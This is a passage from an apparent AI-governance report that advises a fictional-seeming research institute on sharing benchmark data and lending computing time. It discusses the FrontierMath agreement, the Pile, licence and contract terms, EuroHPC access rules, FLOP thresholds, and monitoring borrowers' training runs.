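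One contributor, a mathematician, had guessed as much. In the discussion under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, they recall drafting an e-mail to withdraw from the project because it seemed to do less for safety and more for capabilities than their other research. They never sent it, and later thought staying had been right, mainly because of what they learned. Another contributor might have withdrawn if Epoch had told them who the sponsor was.

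The ban on training was the weakest part of the arrangement. Besiroglu described it as "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". In many countries a spoken promise can bind a company, but Epoch would have had to prove what the two sides said. The wording would also allow a company to repeatedly test new versions of its model on the problems, as long as it never trained on them.

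### What outsiders could check

OpenAI's answer went further than the promise. The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce quotes a statement by Nat McAleese of OpenAI that the company did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. McAleese wrote that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. If the statement is accurate, OpenAI didn't use the problems to train those two models or guide their development, but the statement doesn't cover later models.

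Outsiders had no way to confirm it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero for explaining how it acquired its data, because the company describes o3's training data only in broad terms, such as public internet text and material from partners. Outsiders also could not see when OpenAI's staff opened the files.

The score itself was easier to test, at least in principle. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure but said publicly that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until the holdout set was ready. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought the holdout set would be an illusion, because OpenAI would have the 50 problem statements and could find mathematicians to solve them just as Epoch could, and might even pay the same ones.

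Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, which proved too pessimistic. Epoch tested the public version of o3 within days of its release in April 2025. Its result was lower than OpenAI's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, probably because the version OpenAI announced in December used more computing power. So the test neither confirmed the December figure nor gave any sign of cheating.

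Epoch could make better comparisons once the holdout set existed. By then the benchmark had a main part (Tiers 1 to 3) and a harder part (Tier 4). According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems in the main part and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20 completely, so Romer's objection does not apply to them. The first row below comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

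| Model and part of the benchmark | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. On Tier 4, both models did worse on those problems. The main part shows a ten-point gap consistent with memorisation, but Epoch did not find either of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. With only 53 held-back solutions, chance alone typically produces a difference of seven or eight points. Epoch would have had to hold back about 160, alongside the 237 it shared, for a ten-point gap to be significant at the usual 95 percent level. The figures also come from the first version of the benchmark, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that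 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not train these models heavily on the solutions, but it doesn't show whether FrontierMath helped OpenAI. If the company used the visible problems to find a better training method, the resulting model would improve on the hidden problems too, and the comparison would not reveal this.

### How a benchmark helps without training

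Developers improve models largely by hill climbing, which means changing something, running a test and keeping the change if the score rises. A benchmark that most models already pass is useless for this because every version gets nearly the same score.

A developer's current model might answer 25 percent of Ostrand's medical questions correctly, and a new training method might raise this to 30 percent. If the two test runs vary independently, the new method will score higher on 300 questions about 92 percent of the time. On an older test of the same length, where the true scores are 97 and 97.5 percent, it will score higher only about 65 percent of the time. The developer makes dozens of such choices for each model, and it makes far fewer mistakes with Ostrand's questions than with the older test, even if it never trains on them.

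Some systems use a second model to grade each step of the first model's reasoning. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that difficult problems with worked solutions would also be good for checking such a grader, though the post doesn't claim that OpenAI did this.

How often the developer can run the test therefore matters more than whether it ever sees a score. One commenter there doesn't object to a private benchmark that Epoch applies only to new releases, but worries about one that OpenAI can run whenever it wants. A yearly result shows a developer how well its models perform, but nightly results can also guide its daily work on them.

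Another commenter thinks the whole effect is small, because OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training problems as a test or hired mathematicians itself with a little more delay. His critic concedes that the delay would not have been long if the same mathematicians were willing to work for OpenAI directly, but some of them probably weren't. Ostrand can estimate the effect of sharing questions by how long a developer would need to replace them. If a developer needs two months to hire doctors and write 300 equivalent questions, Ostrand's questions give it a two-month head start. For a skill that only a few dozen people in the world can test, the head start could be much longer.

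There is also a case for letting developers run the test, because getting the best results from a model can require a great deal of computing. The same commenter estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $400,000 on one attempt at another benchmark, about the salaries of two or three researchers at Epoch. An institute that shares nothing may therefore underestimate what a model can do and falsely reassure governments.

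Epoch AI accepts this trade in *Our Funding*, where it acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI, describes itself as neutral on whether that is good, and gives priority to public understanding. It had no non-contribution rule to break. Its mistake was to let mathematicians contribute when they didn't know who would use their work, and several of them might have applied a stricter rule than Epoch's.

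### The Pile and its users

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, took the opposite approach. At the end of 2020 it released the Pile, 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources for training language models (BigDATAwire, *Are Tech Giants ‘Piling’ On Small Content Creators to Train Their AI?*, 2024). Anyone could download it. The aim was to lower barriers for people outside the big technology companies, according to TechRadar's *Investigation finds companies are training AI models with YouTube content without permission*. *The Pile (dataset)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Connor Leahy as an author. Two years after the release, Leahy was running Conjecture under its strict rules about secrets.

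The big companies downloaded the Pile as well. Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*, an investigation published jointly with Wired, found that Anthropic, Nvidia, Apple and Salesforce had used one part of it, the subtitles of 173,536 YouTube videos. The evidence for Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce is strong, because they named the Pile in their own research papers, as TweakTown's *Apple and NVIDIA busted swiping YouTube videos to train AI models* notes. The evidence for Anthropic is a statement from a spokesperson, who described the subtitles as a very small part of the dataset.

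Companies used the Pile for different purposes. CryptoSlate's *AI training dataset used by tech giants allegedly created by scraping YouTube* reports that Apple trained OpenELM on it, an efficient model meant to run on people's own devices, and that Salesforce described its own use as academic and research work. It also lists Bloomberg and Databricks as users. Of all these companies, only Anthropic is a frontier developer in the sense used here, so the reports don't show that the Pile was used mainly by frontier developers.

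They don't show the reverse either. Investigators found these companies because the companies had disclosed their training data, and a developer that discloses nothing would not appear on the list. Finding the Pile's text in a model would be weak evidence that its developer used the Pile, because the developer could have got the same text elsewhere. Nieman Lab reports that film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles were used to train models from Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Anthropic and many others. The Pile includes text from OpenSubtitles, but a company can also use that public collection directly.

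The Pile probably saved large companies only a little work, since they can collect text themselves. It saved small groups much more, as intended. Under a rule like Ostrand's, this is only a partial defence, because some of those small groups might later become race participants.

EleutherAI could not have reversed the decision in any case. In August 2023 an anti-piracy group got Books3, the Pile's collection of pirated books, taken offline, but people who had already downloaded it still had their copies.

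### Five conditions compared

Ostrand has several ways to share its questions that fall between the Pile's open release and the FrontierMath contract. These options differ most in who can act when someone breaks the terms.

| Condition | Who can enforce it, and against whom | Have courts or regulators done so? |
|---|---|---|
| Open licence | The copyright holder, against users who ignore a condition such as crediting the author | Yes, for software |
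| Non-commercial or use-restricted licence | The copyright holder, against users whose copying would be illegal without the licence | Courts have interpreted non-commercial terms; no court appears to have enforced a ban on developing AI |
| Named-user agreement | The institution, against whoever signed | Courts routinely enforce signed contracts, but apparently not yet a ban on training with a benchmark |
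| Access without download | The institution, by ending a user's access | It seldom needs them |
| Holdout set | The institution, by keeping questions or answers secret | It seldom needs them |

An open licence lets anyone use the data, usually on condition that they name the author. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court confirmed that the owner of freely licensed software can sue for copyright infringement when a user breaks such conditions. This helps Ostrand very little, because a developer can train on the questions and comply with the licence by crediting Ostrand.

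A restricted licence forbids certain uses. IIIM, for example, offered programmers a paragraph forbidding military use. "Non-commercial" is the most common restriction, but it permits more than it appears to. In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), a publisher had licensed its teaching materials for non-commercial use and sued a copy shop that charged schools for copying them. The publisher lost because the schools' own use was non-commercial. A company's research department could also argue, as Salesforce did, that it uses the data for research. Ostrand would do better to specify that listed developers may not use the material to train, test or compare general AI models.

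Even that wording depends on copyright, which is a weak basis for it. A licence grants permission, so a user who doesn't need permission can ignore its limits. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US judge held that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Other judges may disagree, and European law has its own exceptions. The plaintiffs in that case were authors, but EleutherAI had compiled the Pile mostly from other people's writing, so it would have had few rights of its own to enforce even if it had attached strict terms.

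A named-user agreement avoids this problem because each user signs it. Ostrand can check applicants first, as IIIM does with its partners, and can sue anyone who signs the agreement and breaks it. It usually can't sue a third party who receives a leaked copy. Most academic data agreements also specify no penalty, and Ostrand would struggle to prove what it had lost if a breach improved a model's score by two points.

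Regulators have occasionally gone further than contracts do. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete users' photos and the face-recognition models it had built with them. But the commission was protecting consumers whom the company had misled, so an institute that regrets an agreement with a developer can't count on the same help.

Access without download means that Ostrand keeps the questions and runs the test itself. It can limit the number of tests and stop them at any time without going to court. But frontier developers rarely hand over their models, so Ostrand has to send each question to the developer's computers, where the company can record it. After the first test, the developer may have all 300 questions, with only the answers still secret.

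Ostrand can limit the damage with a holdout set, keeping 100 questions off the developer's machines until it needs an independent check, so that nobody can prepare for them. It can use these questions properly only once, and then has to write more. A holdout set keeps the score reliable, but it doesn't prevent an indirect contribution through the other 200 questions.

The FrontierMath agreement most resembled a named-user agreement, except that the user, OpenAI, also owned the data. Epoch therefore had no copyright to enforce, and its only protection against OpenAI training on the data was the spoken promise not to.

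### Clauses for a better agreement

Epoch has since fixed part of this. It built a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announces a pilot version of 14 problems, with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and commits to offering all buyers the same terms and never selling exclusive access. A buyer that solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed it. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the new benchmark, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. Epoch now also commits to disclosing all sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

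These changes deal with ownership, exclusivity and secrecy. They leave open whether a developer should be able to run the checks as often as it likes, which matters less to Epoch than to an institute with a non-contribution rule. Ostrand's rule also forbids it to take a developer's money, so it would need a funder like Schmidt Sciences from the start. If the board still decided that a developer should have some access to the medical questions, a written agreement would need at least these clauses:

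1. Ostrand owns the questions and answers, and the developer receives only a right to have its models tested, for one year at a time. OpenAI owned FrontierMath outright.
2. The developer may not train on the questions, write similar ones, check a grading model with them or use the scores to choose between training methods. The FrontierMath promise, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training.
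3. Ostrand runs the test, at most four times a year and only on finished models, and reports a single total score. The developer deletes the questions from its records within a day. OpenAI had the files and could test whenever it chose.
4. Before the first test, Ostrand sets aside 100 questions, and the developer receives neither the questions nor the answers. The doctors who wrote them promise not to sell them elsewhere. Epoch was still building its holdout set when OpenAI announced its score, and planned to share the statements.
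5. Ostrand publishes the agreement on the day both sides sign it. Before that, it tells every doctor who the developer is and what it will receive, and removes the questions of anyone who objects. Many FrontierMath contributors learned of OpenAI's role only after they had finished.
6. Ostrand may share the questions with public testing bodies and other independent evaluators without the developer's consent. Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission.
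7. The developer records every use of the questions and lets an auditor whom both sides accept inspect those records. If it breaks the agreement, it loses access and pays a fixed sum to a hospital charity, since Ostrand can't take the money itself. Nobody outside OpenAI could verify McAleese's statement, and no published term set a penalty if it was false.

A developer's lawyers will probably object most to the seventh clause, and its engineers to the third. If the developer refuses both clauses, Ostrand should withhold the questions from it and give them only to the university and the government testing body.

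The second clause is the hardest to enforce, even with an auditor, because a team can't forget a score. A developer that sees a result of 25 percent learns that its model is weak at medicine, and it can then hire its own doctors to find out why. If the board thinks the score alone would help the developer too much, Ostrand has to withhold it as well. But then Ostrand can't publish the score either, and hospitals that use the model won't learn how often it is wrong.

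## Lending computing time

Ostrand can control computing time more easily than a dataset, as long as someone there checks how borrowers use the machines. It can stop lending its processors in the middle of a run, whereas it can't take back a dataset question that a developer has already read. Because it owns the machines, it can also measure what a borrower does with them.

Ostrand turned down its former student's start-up because the business plan named the buyers of its training methods. Suppose the start-up applies again, this time to use the idle nights to train a small language model for Danish law firms, and the application doesn't mention any frontier developer. Public computing centres handle far more applications than Ostrand ever will, so their rules are a natural place to start.

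### How public centres allocate time

EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union, its partner states and private members, buys supercomputers that national centres run. Under a 2021 EU regulation, since amended, it allocates up to half the time on its largest machines, and the host countries allocate the rest. Public researchers pay nothing, and small companies can get free time for their own innovation. Other scientists normally review applications for free time. Companies can also buy time at market prices, up to 20 percent of EuroHPC's share, which is at most a tenth of the time on a large machine. According to 2021 slides from ENCCS, which trains and supports supercomputer users in Sweden, paying customers skip the scientific review, but EuroHPC excludes anyone under an EU embargo.

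AI companies have a faster route. EuroHPC sets aside up to 30 percent of its computing time for industrial AI projects and admits winners of a European start-up award "without further evaluation", according to slides from EuroHPC JU (2025). LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, from the centre that runs EuroHPC's machine in Finland, promises a decision within four working days on requests for up to 50,000 processor-hours.

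These centres forbid little. The regulation requires use of the machines to focus on civilian applications, although the EU can demand access for security and defence. Most users have to share their results openly, but small companies working on private innovation don't. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*, users also agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications and to file a final report. None of these terms restricts work that makes general AI systems more capable, and the call for scientific users, EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*, invites work on large language models.

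France's national centres have stricter rules about honesty. The TGCC is a computing centre run by the CEA, the French atomic energy commission. The CEA's *TGCC User Policy* (2025) limits users to the purpose for which they received access. They may not share accounts or hide their identity, they must connect from an address they have declared, and the CEA can ban anyone who breaks the rules. Companies as well as academics must publish the work they did on the national machines, according to *10,000 open science projects in open data* (2023) from GENCI, the agency that funds the machines. Anyone can search the project descriptions online. But a company would not break any of these rules by training a rival to the best American models if it had declared that purpose.

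### Companies that trained on public machines

The usual example is Mistral, a French developer that reportedly used Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy. The evidence is thin. In niko32's Hugging Face thread *Which Mistral datacenter was used for training*, someone replies that it "looks like" Mistral used Leonardo and links to the company's announcement of its first model, but doesn't show how much of the training took place there.

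Mistral's later growth is better documented. Red Hot Cyber's *Mistral AI Unveils Powerful Open Source Models for Advanced AI Applications* (2025) reports that the company trained Mistral Large 3 on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors. VentureBeat's *Microsoft-backed Mistral launches European AI cloud to compete with AWS and Azure* describes Mistral's reasoning models as rivalling OpenAI's most advanced systems. If Leonardo did help Mistral at the start, a public centre helped a race participant, meaning an organisation that tries to match or overtake frontier developers.

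Domyn, an Italian company, is a firmer case. Domyn (2026) announced in May that it had used Leonardo to train a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It called CINECA, the consortium that runs Leonardo, a long-time partner, and claimed that the model stands "shoulder-to-shoulder with the leading models from the US and China". That claim is advertising, and a model of this size is unlikely to match the largest systems. But the announcement shows that the company wants to compete with them, and that a public centre can knowingly help it do so.

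Some companies that use public machines aren't racing to build more powerful AI. GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025) describes a French-centred language model that a community led by the software company LINAGORA trained on Jean Zay, another national machine, as an open alternative to models dominated by English. An institute with a non-contribution rule would want to distinguish this project from Domyn's, but the access terms don't require anyone to do so.

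### Who is asking, and for what

Ostrand should first check who will use the processors and who owns that user. EuroHPC decides eligibility mainly by where an applicant lives or has its office, so a company partly owned by a foreign developer can qualify. Ostrand should ask for the names of all shareholders with 10 percent or more and of anyone with a right to acquire shares later. If a frontier developer owns 8 percent of the start-up and has an option to buy the rest, the option matters much more than the current stake. The start-up should also have to report any change of owner during the loan, so that Ostrand can reconsider.

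The borrower should also declare a specific purpose. "A language model for Danish law firms" could mean a small model trained on court judgments, or a general model with a few judgments added at the end of training. The application should therefore state the model's size, the training data, the tests that will decide whether it works, and everyone who will receive the model, the code or the results. Failed experiments should count as results, because a developer would pay to know which methods to avoid. The contract then limits the loan to the declared purpose, as the CEA's policy does.

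The start-up answers that it will train a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and that only the start-up and its law firms will receive the model. This answer is specific enough for Ostrand to compare with what happens on the machines.

### Calculating a FLOP budget

Ostrand estimates how many FLOP, or arithmetic operations, a loan allows by multiplying the number of processors, the seconds they run, the top speed of each, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, sixteen H100s perform 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second and reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. A thousand reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

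*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would limit AI training runs by their total computation. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and larger runs would be illegal. The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

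Assuming that Ostrand's 256 processors are H100s, its loans compare with these thresholds as follows.

| Amount of computing | Processor-hours | FLOP at 40% of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Work that needs no project statement at Ostrand | up to 2,000 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 16 processors for 18 days | 7,000 | 10^22 (monitored) |
| The largest request on EuroHPC's four-day route | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10^22 |
| One month of Ostrand's idle nights | 76,800 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
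| 1,000 processors for 29 days | 702,000 | 10^24 (prohibited) |

So a request that EuroHPC may approve within four days could cover a run seven times larger than the treaty's monitoring threshold. The figure would be lower on EuroHPC machines with slower processors. Some awards are much larger. EuroHPC JU's *Minerva v. 2* records an award of 7 million node-hours on Leonardo for the next version of an Italian language model. Each node holds several processors, but even with only one older A100 per node, running at 40 percent of its 312 trillion operations a second, the award would provide 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A single run that used the whole award would be about three times the limit.

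The machines are also getting larger. The draft *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (Council of the European Union, 2025) describes the best existing centres as suited mainly to mid-range models and plans "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips for the next frontier models. The Council adopted it as *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). At the H100's speed, 100,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

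Ostrand can check a borrower's request with a rule of thumb: training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The start-up's model would need 6 × 10^9 × 10^11, or 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 420 processor-hours. The start-up has asked for a month of idle nights, which is more than 180 times as much. Teams often have failed first attempts and repeat runs, but an ordinary number of these would not explain a factor of 180. Before agreeing, Ostrand should ask what the remaining hours are for.

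A lender has to convert a budget in FLOP into hours to enforce it, and the conversion can be wrong. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would cut the 29 days to about 15. Ostrand should assume the faster rate when it sets a limit, or a borrower who uses 8-bit numbers will get about twice the intended computing.

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much computing it takes to make a model dangerous, and that a given amount produces more capability every year. Their upper limit is already below what several openly available models used, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would also restrict little at Ostrand, whose whole cluster would need 114 days of uninterrupted work to reach it. Ostrand could sensibly set a much lower limit, such as 10^22 FLOP in total for each borrower per year, and require board approval for anything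 above it.

### What the machines reveal during a run

The scheduler, the program that assigns work to processors, already logs each job's account, start, end and number of processors. Ostrand can use those logs to calculate the most FLOP a borrower could have used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes the same point about commercial providers, which keep this information for billing. The logs also show patterns, such as twenty jobs of equal length, each with one setting changed, which look like a comparison of training methods. But a borrower can name a program anything, so a file called "danish_law_final" may contain something unrelated to Danish law.

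Network traffic also indicates how the processors work together. When many processors train one model, they exchange corrections after every step, so traffic between them rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A job on a single processor doesn't produce this rhythm. A model answering users mostly receives short questions and sends short answers. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 20 gigabytes, and Ostrand can see a transfer of that size out of the cluster even if the borrower encrypts it.

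Power use is harder to fake. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that training keeps thousands of processors near full power for days or months, while the load from inference (using a finished model) varies with demand. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements of an H100 server that peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, and a study in which training servers peaked together and left only about 3 percent of their power capacity spare, compared with 21 percent for inference.

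*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably distinguish training, inference and other computing. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reports encouraging results for a single processor. He put a coil around the power supply of an H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. His 930 recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted them into the three groups with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The main sign of training was the point in each step when the program updates the model's parameters.

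This result comes from laboratory tests on one chip. Gargiulo made a further 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways, so the 97 percent applies only to borrowers who weren't hiding anything. Even for them, if borrowers declared 1,000 jobs a month as inference and ten were really training, a classifier with a 3 percent error rate would flag about 30 honest jobs along with the ten.

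Ostrand could also read power and activity figures from the processors' own software, which costs nothing extra. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests this approach on 93 training jobs, 59 of which its researchers had disguised as something else. Gargiulo objects that an operator can falsify such readings. This is a serious problem for a treaty inspector visiting a suspicious company, but less so for Ostrand, which is itself the operator and only has to make sure that borrowers can't alter the software that takes the readings.

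Measuring a whole building is harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the load behind one electricity meter as a dominant training run plus many smaller jobs, and looks for the rhythm of the dominant run. The smaller jobs can have similar rhythms, which makes the dominant run harder to detect. If the start-up ran its experiments at a large public centre, they would be among those smaller jobs.

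The line between training and inference may also become less reliable as models gain more from computing they do after training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In any case, the start-up has openly said that it will train a model. Ostrand wants to know what it is training and for whom, and a power meter can't distinguish a model for Danish lawyers from a test of a method that a developer will buy.

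### The report at the end

The borrower therefore has to report afterwards on how it used the loan. The report should list every model it trained, the hours each one took, where copies are now, and who received the code or the findings. Ostrand can check the hours against its logs. EuroHPC already requires a final report, and its public record of the Minerva award gives the amount, machine, period and purpose. Ostrand's main addition would be the list of recipients.

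That list can never be complete for an openly released model. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* describes a model trained on a public machine in Barcelona that researchers and companies may freely use and adapt. Domyn also released its model for anyone to download. A borrower that plans an open release should say so in its application, because after the release it can report only the date.

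Borrowers also tend to send their reports late, or not at all, once they have what they wanted. Ostrand could hold back the last tenth of the hours until it receives an interim report, and refuse further loans to anyone who doesn't send the final one.

### What a training budget misses

The largest gap is small experiments that fall below the monitoring threshold. Suppose the start-up follows its original plan and compares twenty training methods, each on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Each run takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, a seventeenth of the threshold. All twenty take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 11 percent of the computing available in one month of idle nights. If the best method reduces the computing a developer needs for a 10^26 FLOP training run by 5 percent, it saves 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 400 times what the start-up borrowed.

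A real project shows how a method can be the main product of public computing. The French company Dragon LLM developed a new model design with access to Leonardo and JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* praises the design for achieving high performance with less computing, and says it is meant to power future language models. The Commission wanted that result, but under Ostrand's rule the project would go to the board because of that description, however small the models were.

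Counting a borrower's total computing for the year instead of its largest run helps a little, since the twenty experiments would exceed an annual limit of 10^22. But a start-up that ran only twelve experiments would stay under the limit and might still find the best method. Ostrand has to screen for methods by reading the proposal, because it can learn so little about them from the amount of computing.

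A training budget also leaves out computing time spent generating training data. A finished model can write or translate millions of pages for another model to learn from, but this counts as inference. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* describes 3 million processor-hours on Leonardo for an open dataset of this kind in several European languages. At the A100 rate used above, the same hours could supply about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, which the treaty would prohibit in a single run. Generating text usually uses the processors less efficiently, so the number of operations is probably lower. Because a budget that covers only training would include none of these hours, Ostrand should count all processor-hours, whatever the borrower does with them.

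Finally, a borrower can split its work by opening accounts under two names, or by training for a month at one centre, saving the half-trained model and continuing at another. Researchers move between centres for ordinary reasons. The project in EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* planned to move from Leonardo to a machine in Barcelona because its computing time was running out and the other machine had newer processors. But if four centres each allow 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a borrower can use 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total without exceeding any centre's limit.

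*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites an argument that authorities can detect such splitting if every host classifies its own workloads. Someone would also have to compare the results across hosts. Ostrand can at least require borrowers to list all other computing they use for the project, and check the list against public records such as GENCI's and EuroHPC's. Those records won't include time the borrower rents from a commercial cloud.

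### Privacy and confidential research

Each of these checks exposes something about the borrower. System administrators at the TGCC can see everything that users store or send there, including e-mail. The CEA has declared to the French data protection authority that it monitors individual users, stating the purpose and how long it keeps the records. It forbids administrators to reveal what they learn. The EU's regulation also obliges centres to protect trade secrets and personal data. The audits it requires cover costs and access times, but not the contents of users' files.

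Ostrand has good reason to start the same way. A hospital that trains a model on patient records can't let a project officer browse them. A researcher with an unpublished idea may fear that Ostrand's staff, who work on similar questions, will use it first. Logs, traffic volumes and power readings reveal far less than files do, so Ostrand can collect them for every loan. Someone who does no research of their own should review this data.

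But these readings can't show what a model is for, so Ostrand will sometimes have to inspect the code. It could do so when the measured hours differ from the declared hours by more than 20 percent, or when the pattern of jobs doesn't fit the declared purpose. Two people should inspect the code and tell the borrower what they looked at. They usually won't need to look at the data, since the training method is visible in the code.

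A borrower that cheats carefully would keep its hours within 20 percent and never trigger an inspection. Random inspections would catch some of these borrowers. If Ostrand inspects one loan in twenty, a borrower that cheats on four loans has a 19 percent chance of being caught at least once. If it inspects one in four, the chance is 68 percent, as long as the inspectors recognise cheating when they see it. Ostrand might make a dozen loans a year, so inspecting one in four would mean three inspections. GENCI processed 2,489 projects in 2025, so the same rate there would mean more than 600 inspections, many of them searching the files of scientists who had done nothing unusual.

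Strict confidentiality also protects a borrower that splits its work between centres, because a centre that isn't allowed to reveal anything about its users can't warn the others. Ostrand can solve part of this by asking each borrower to agree, in the application form, that Ostrand may tell other centres only the borrower's name, total hours and declared purpose. A company with a secret product may refuse even that, and it can rent processors commercially instead.

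## Finding out whether shared research and data were used

Ostrand can check a borrower's jobs while they run on Ostrand's machines, but people use its papers and datasets elsewhere, and most have no duty to report it. The board wants to know about this use because it has been guessing how much developers save by using Ostrand's methods and how soon they would have found those methods themselves. It can look for signs of Ostrand's research in what companies publish, and for signs of its data in how their finished models behave.

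### Citations, patents and names

Suppose Ostrand published its error detector two years ago. The easiest check is to see who cites the paper. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that more than half of the references in papers on language processing were to academic work, both in companies' papers and in universities'.

A citation search can find use of Ostrand's work only by people who write papers, and the most important AI companies publish few. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 3,578 papers on generative AI from universities and 1,527 from companies. Adjusted for shared authorship, OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* describes a July 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, which found that more than half of 317 AI companies worth over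 a billion dollars each had never led a research paper. OpenAI employs about 4,500 people, and eight of its researchers had written five or more papers.

Patents record some of the work that papers miss. A patent lists earlier work that bears on the invention, including scientific papers, and economists have long used these lists to measure how companies draw on public science. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) cites a 1997 finding that about 75 percent of the references in US industry patents came from public sources such as universities and government institutes. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) examined 6.6 million citations from company patents to science in all fields. It found that 2 percent went to the company's own papers and 18 percent to outside research that built on those papers. The other 80 percent went to research with no connection to the company, though some of that came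 from other companies.

For AI specifically, *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) measured how readily patents from one sector cite patents from another. US companies scored 0.475 for citing research institutions, while the institutions scored about 0.90 for citing one another. The study concludes that knowledge flowing from public to private bodies is central to AI innovation in both countries. This is the best available measurement of the flow Ostrand worries about, but it covers only patented inventions. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train models often prefers to keep it secret. Patent offices also usually publish an application 18 months after filing, so a method that others would have found within six months is no longer new when it is published.

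A citation also doesn't prove that the cited work was used. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026), which studied papers that cite patents, warns that the link alone cannot establish that the patented knowledge entered the research. The same is true when patents cite papers, since a patent lawyer may cite Ostrand's paper only to explain why the client's invention is different.

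An institution can sometimes learn more from the names on papers and patents than from their citations. ITIF's *27 percent of inventors who have earned AI patents* (2020) reports that 27 percent of AI patents had an inventor who had also published an academic AI paper, compared with less than 10 percent of all patents. In the Herald Business account, 38 percent of the companies' authors also held a post at a university or research institute. If one of the detector's inventors later appears on a developer's paper about choosing training examples, Ostrand has a better lead than a citation would give it.

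Ostrand might also release the detector as a software package. Public programs that need the package list it by name, so anyone can count them, but this count misses developers' private training code. Download figures are a poor substitute because automated systems often download a package again every time they rebuild a program, so ten thousand downloads could come from one company or from a thousand students.

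### What developers no longer publish

Technical reports once described a model's design, its data and much of the training method. Outsiders could check them for a particular technique, and investigators found several users of the Pile this way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, found that Meta's score fell by 23 points in a year. Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4. Google acknowledged that it didn't disclose 30 of the 100 items, but argued that details of computing and design could expose trade secrets and help competitors copy its models, and that details of training data could help someone poison the data.

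Google DeepMind has also slowed the publication of its research. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, citing the Financial Times, reports a six-month embargo on research the company considers strategic. One researcher there told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." The 2017 Transformer paper introduced the network design behind today's language models. According to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent.

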